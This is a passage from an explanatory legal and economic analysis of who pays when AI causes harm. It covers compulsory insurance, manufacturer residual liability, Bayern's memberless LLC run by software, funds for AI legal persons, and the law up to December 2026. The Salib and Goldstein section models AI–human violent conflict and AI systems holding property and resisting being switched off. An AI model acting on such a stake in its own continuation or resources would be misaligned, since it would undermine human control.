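Kovač recommended placing AI in existing legal categories and relying mainly on safety regulation that applies before harm occurs. The article takes an example from Shavell in which a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could pay for the expected harm of $10,000, but only a tenth of the actual damage. A regulator can require the firm to take precautions before it starts operating, which does not depend on the firm being able to pay after an accident.

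The article also discusses Shavell's other remedies, including liability for those who control the injurer, minimum assets and compulsory insurance. It also points to compensation funds such as the American vaccine injury programme, which uses a tax on vaccines to pay people harmed by them, without requiring proof of fault. Kovač noted that a similar tax could finance a fund for AI, and that a specialised agency like the US Food and Drug Administration could supervise superhuman AI.

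Safety regulators are unlikely to have written a rule against a failure that a system's designers did not expect, and Kovač acknowledged that regulators have limited knowledge of risks and the cost of reducing them. Regulators could still require precautions that do not depend on predicting the particular failure, such as gradual release, continuous monitoring or a reliable way of switching the system off.

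The European bodies also recognised that human defendants might lack money. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered compulsory insurance more suitable for technologies that could cause more frequent or severe harm, and whose operators were less likely to be able to pay victims themselves. But it warned that insurers might refuse to cover a new risk they had little data on, in which case a duty to insure would keep the technology off the market. Where insurance was compulsory, the group wanted a compensation fund for damage caused by uninsured or unidentified technology.

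The European Parliament wanted compulsory insurance for all operators of high-risk AI systems. It feared that operators would choose the cheapest policy over the best cover if lawmakers left the design of this insurance entirely to the market. It also opposed an EU compensation scheme that would use public money to fill gaps in insurance. It accepted that existing law might not be enough when the hacker who caused the harm was untraceable or had no money.

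### Leaving the remaining liability with the manufacturer

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which would often give the victim a better-funded defendant than the robot. If only the operator or only the victim was careless, the careless party bears the loss. If both were careless, the loss falls on the operator, the victim or both, depending on which version of the negligence rule applies. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

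They chose the manufacturer because it controls research into safer robots, not because it is rich. A court can judge whether an operator ignored a warning or skipped maintenance, but it can hardly tell how much research a manufacturer should have done. If the manufacturer must pay for the remaining accidents, the court doesn't have to decide that.

In the model, a manufacturer that spends r on research reduces expected harm to A/r, where A reflects the size of the possible loss, how carefully people behave and how much they engage in the activity. When everyone else is careful, the manufacturer bears the costs of both the research and the expected harm, so it minimises r + A/r. The minimum is at r = √A, where research spending is efficient because another dollar of it reduces expected harm by one dollar.

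An invented example shows why the manufacturer's own solvency matters. If A is 4 and money is measured in millions of dollars, a manufacturer that can pay in full spends $2 million on research, which leaves expected harm of $2 million. If it could pay only a quarter of any loss, it would minimise r + 1/r and spend $1 million. Expected harm would double to $4 million, and victims would recover only a quarter of it.

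The rule protects strangers even if buyers know nothing about safety. A manufacturer has to cover its expected damages in the price, so in a competitive market a dangerous robot costs more than a safe one. The manufacturer could also charge for each mile or operation in proportion to the risk. Paying these small amounts in advance would discourage excessive use, even by an operator who could never pay for a serious accident.

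Shavell's 2020 proposal would send damages to the state, but Guerra and colleagues preferred that victims receive them, both as compensation and as a reason to sue.

Guerra and colleagues stated that the efficiency of their rule does not depend on the operator's assets. This holds for accidents in which the operator was careful, because the manufacturer pays for those. But as Shavell showed, an operator with very few assets may find it cheaper to be careless. The manufacturer then owes nothing under the rule, and the victim can claim only against an operator who cannot pay. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install recorders that can prove an operator's negligence, which would encourage operators with money to take care. If the operator has no money, the same evidence could leave the victim without a claim against anyone who can pay.

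An earlier proposal by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier would make the manufacturer liable when the user of a dangerous product is insolvent. Guerra and colleagues distinguish it from their own rule, but a legislature could combine the two. The manufacturer would then pay for accidents that happened despite everyone's care, and for any damages a careless operator could not afford.

Neither rule helps if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Guerra and colleagues note that such a firm no longer responds to the threat of liability, although its robots may still be in use. They suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or requiring periodic inspections and withdrawing permission to operate dangerous models.

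Their model also assumes that a human operator has some control over the robot. If nobody does, the rule makes the manufacturer strictly liable, with a defence if the victim was careless. With no operator to share the cost, compensation and deterrence both depend on the manufacturer's assets and insurance.

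## Proposals to give AI persons assets, and the law up to December 2026

The main reply to the asset objection is that a legislature that can create a legal person can also decide how much money it must have. An AI person would be judgment-proof only if the law let it start with nothing and stay that way. The proposals differ over where the money would come from, who would control it and what would happen if it ran out.

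### A company run by software

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern showed how software might use money without any new law on AI. He observed that bitcoin does not depend on banks that check who their customers are. Anyone with the right private key, a secret code, can spend the coins. A program with a key could therefore charge customers for storing their data and pay for the computers it runs on. It could also run a network of vending machines by paying people to restock them.

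Control of a key does not make the program an owner in law. Bayern's solution was to put the program in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose members can settle most of its rules by private agreement. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, developed the method, and Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, repeated its five steps:

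1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as an autonomous system determines.
4. The person transfers the system's equipment to the company.
5. The person withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The LLC is then the legal person, and the software directs it. A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statute does not list it as mandatory. If a state requires a member, two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough. Bayern (2019) concluded that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could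 prevent such companies.

The founder supplies the initial money, customers supply the rest, and the software spends it within the limits of the operating agreement. The method doesn't specify how much the founder must put in. If the money runs out, a victim cannot pierce the veil in the usual way, because the company no longer has any members to pursue.

Bayern offered two partial protections in 2014. The designer would probably remain liable for negligence, since an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs. A state could also require the LLC to pay any judgment against it as a condition of continuing to operate. That would stop an insolvent company from injuring anyone else, but it would not compensate the person already injured.

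Bayern also suggested that future laws might encourage developers to set up LLCs by relieving them of direct liability for what their software does. This would remove the more useful of the two protections, because the developer would then risk only the company's capital.

The method is harder to use in Europe. Bayern and colleagues found that, under the prevailing view in Germany, a company can exist without members only for a transitional period, and that German company directors must be human. Swiss companies also need at least one human on their governing body. A Swiss court might hold that person liable for the software's decisions, though a shareholder could agree to cover the cost. British private companies need one human director but no minimum capital. A human director gives the victim another person to sue, but the founder could choose someone with little money.

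### A fund required by law

*Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (Novelli, 2022) proposed a limited legal status for AI systems that behave unpredictably and could do serious harm. In one version, everyone involved in developing, producing, supplying and using a system would pay into its assets. A public register would show how much the system owned, and a certificate would describe its autonomy and error rate to help insurers set premiums. The system could earn money to add to its reserve and might eventually buy its own insurance, as Solum had imagined.

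The AI would have what lawyers call dependent personhood. Like a company, it would hold rights and duties but rely on people to exercise some of them. Contributors to its fund would set the guidelines for managing the money. People would remain liable for negligence, misuse and clear errors in programming or manufacture, while the fund would pay for accidents caused by the system's own autonomous behavior. Novelli admitted that it might be difficult to show that an accident had this cause.

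If the fund ran out, Novelli saw no particular obstacle to piercing the veil and making the contributors pay. The system could also be designed to block any transaction its assets did not cover.

This would compensate victims better than the European Parliament's version of electronic personhood, which required no assets. The fund's effect on care is less certain. Novelli accepted that sharing the cost of accidents could give manufacturers less reason to make systems safer. Suppose, in the worked example from Shavell's model, that five parties each put $20,000 into a fund of $100,000, and that only the developer can make the system safer. The victim of an accident would receive the full $100,000. But the developer would lose only its own $20,000, so the accident risk would be 5% instead of 1%, as it was for the developer who owned only $20,000. Negligence liability could correct this if a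 court could tell that the developer had done too little, but the fund is meant for accidents in which nobody can prove that.

Novelli replied that buyers prefer safer cars and that the law requires certified safety equipment. But buyers' preferences do less to protect pedestrians, and certification would work just as well if the car were not a legal person.

In a variant of the proposal, producers would supply a fund that pays only the system's owners and users, who would compensate anyone else the system injured. An injured pedestrian would then depend on the owner's wealth or insurance for compensation, as under existing law.

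Novelli also conceded that compulsory insurance alone might be preferable, because it spreads costs in a similar way without giving AI systems as much power. If an insurer can pay the same victims out of the same premiums, personhood needs some further benefit to justify it. Novelli's best candidate is that a victim would have one registered defendant and would not need to work out which of many firms was at fault. But a law could achieve this without personhood by letting victims claim directly from the insurer named in the register.

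### AI systems that earn their own money

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The systems would earn money by selling their services to people and companies, and would decide how to use it.

Salib and Goldstein's main concern is violent conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals, rather than unpaid accident victims. Under current law, a company may switch off such a system or take whatever it earns. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, but a side that attacks while the other does not gets 5,000, so both attack. Enforceable contracts let the two sides make repeated small trades, each worth 3 to each side, for as long as they remain at peace. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could by attacking.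 The numbers are illustrative, and peace also depends on each side trusting the other to choose it.

They treat the asset objection as a reason to give AI systems property. They argue that legal penalties would add little deterrence for a system that already expects its owner to switch it off, but that a system with property would have something to lose.

This also removes the difficulty in applying Shavell's model to robots, because the AI would own the assets, choose the level of care, and want the money for its own purposes. The model then predicts that an AI with few assets would take too little care.

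Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, discussed this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He said a newly released AI might have no money, but a court could make it pay a large judgment out of its earnings over many years. He argued that people and companies can escape debts larger than their assets only because the law allows bankruptcy, and that the law need not offer it to AI.

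The value of that remedy depends on how long the AI can earn. Suppose, in the worked example, that an AI with no savings could pay a victim $10,000 a year. If it could work for ten years, it would have $100,000 to lose, ignoring interest, and would take efficient care. If a better model made it obsolete after two years, it would have only $20,000 to lose, and the accident risk would rise to 5%. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the problem of obsolescence, and Salib agreed that some systems might not earn much. An AI that had to hand over all its earnings would have little reason to keep working, so a court would have to let it keep a share. If the AI held bitcoin, the court might need to seize its private keys.

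Salib would hold the AI liable for much of the harm it caused, because its developer would no longer control it. Developers could still be liable for negligent training, which would give them a reason to be careful before releasing a system. Filan suggested also requiring each AI to buy liability insurance from its developer, who would then pay for accidents even if nobody could prove negligence. Salib objected that a sole seller could charge an extremely high price, and that letting the AI buy from other insurers would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful.

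Owning property could also make an AI more dangerous, since the AI could spend its money on weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could recognise an AI's property only as long as the AI did not use it to become better at harming humans.

### Companies with almost nothing in them

Supporters of AI personhood can point out that the law already allows legal persons to have very little money. A well-known example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by New York's highest court in 1966. A taxi had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum the state required. Walkovszky sued William Carlton personally, alleging that Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies and that they operated as one business.

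The court held that the complaint as written did not justify making Carlton pay. Owners may divide a business among several companies to limit their liability, and the court thought that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and should be liable for the harm that a large taxi fleet was bound to cause. The court allowed Walkovszky to amend the complaint. A later version alleged that Carlton had run the business in a personal capacity, and it survived a further challenge.

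The case weakens any claim that AI persons would be uniquely bad defendants. It also shows why a minimum asset requirement and the possibility of piercing the veil may not be enough. The taxi company met the legal minimum, and the victim could not realistically expect more than that from it.

AI personhood could make this kind of division much easier. Suppose a manufacturer operates 1,000 robots, each a separate legal person with $30,000. Together they have $30 million, but a victim who loses $100,000 can collect only $30,000, and the manufacturer risks only that much in each accident. If all the robots shared one fund, the victim could recover everything, and the manufacturer would take efficient care because the whole loss would be at stake. Novelli left open whether a system sold to many users should have one fund or one for each service, noting that separate funds could be very costly.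 This choice may matter as much to victims as the size of the required contribution.

Companies also have a justification that AI persons may lack. A company's property is separate from its shareholders' property, which lets many people invest in a joint business without risking everything they own. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor argue in *AI as Legal Persons* that this reason applies less to AI, because it is harder to identify a purpose or activity that the people around an AI system share. A single firm that builds and operates a robot is usually a company already and does not need a second legal person to bring investors together.

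A robot's separate assets could still help victims if the firm went bankrupt, because the firm's other creditors could not take money that belonged to the robot. But a trust or an insurance policy could also protect the money from those creditors.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, rejects the comparison with companies on other grounds. Companies consist of people, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to those people, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its developers. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The Expert Group had called personality a formality if the car had enough money. If both arguments are right, few forms of AI personality would improve on existing law.

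Chesterman reaches this point through company law and the 2017 paper on synthetic persons. The chapter recommends strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. It would accept companies set up for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the ordinary rules. This would allow something like Bayern's LLC, but the people behind it could be held liable.

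Alexander and colleagues are more open to personhood for some future systems. They warn about "assetless AI defendants" but mention mandatory insurance as a possible safeguard. They therefore treat a lack of assets as a problem that lawmakers would have to solve, not as a reason to rule out every form of personhood.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a system that would not require AI personhood. Each AI agent would be a registered legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, and software would check the agent's actions against the applicable law as they happened. Victims could use the registry to find out whom to sue, but that person or company might still be unable to pay. The paper does argue that better records would make the risk easier to insure.

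### The law in December 2026

No AI system appears to hold money in its own legal name. Where the law treats AI as an object, any money that software controls belongs to someone else, such as the LLC in Bayern's method. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017, but Novelli and colleagues describe the grant as largely symbolic, with no concrete effect on the enforcement of rights.

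In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested the models without adequate safeguards.

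The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. This addresses part of the unpredictability that led the European Parliament to raise electronic personhood in 2017, but victims must still show a defect, and some harmful behavior may not qualify.

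The directive also allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states do not have to do this, and the directive does not require manufacturers to insure themselves. It therefore leaves to national law much of the problem of developers who cannot pay.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but it would not have made AI systems legal persons either. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement.

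In the United States, a 2022 Idaho law bars the state from granting personhood to AI, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in that state from granting or recognising it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also prevent AI systems from owning property, which would rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

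The Idaho and Utah laws prevent a developer from shifting liability to an AI person without assets, but a developer in either state can still put an AI business into an undercapitalised company. Whether a victim can recover from the owners then depends on the ordinary rules for piercing the corporate veil, as it did for Walkovszky.
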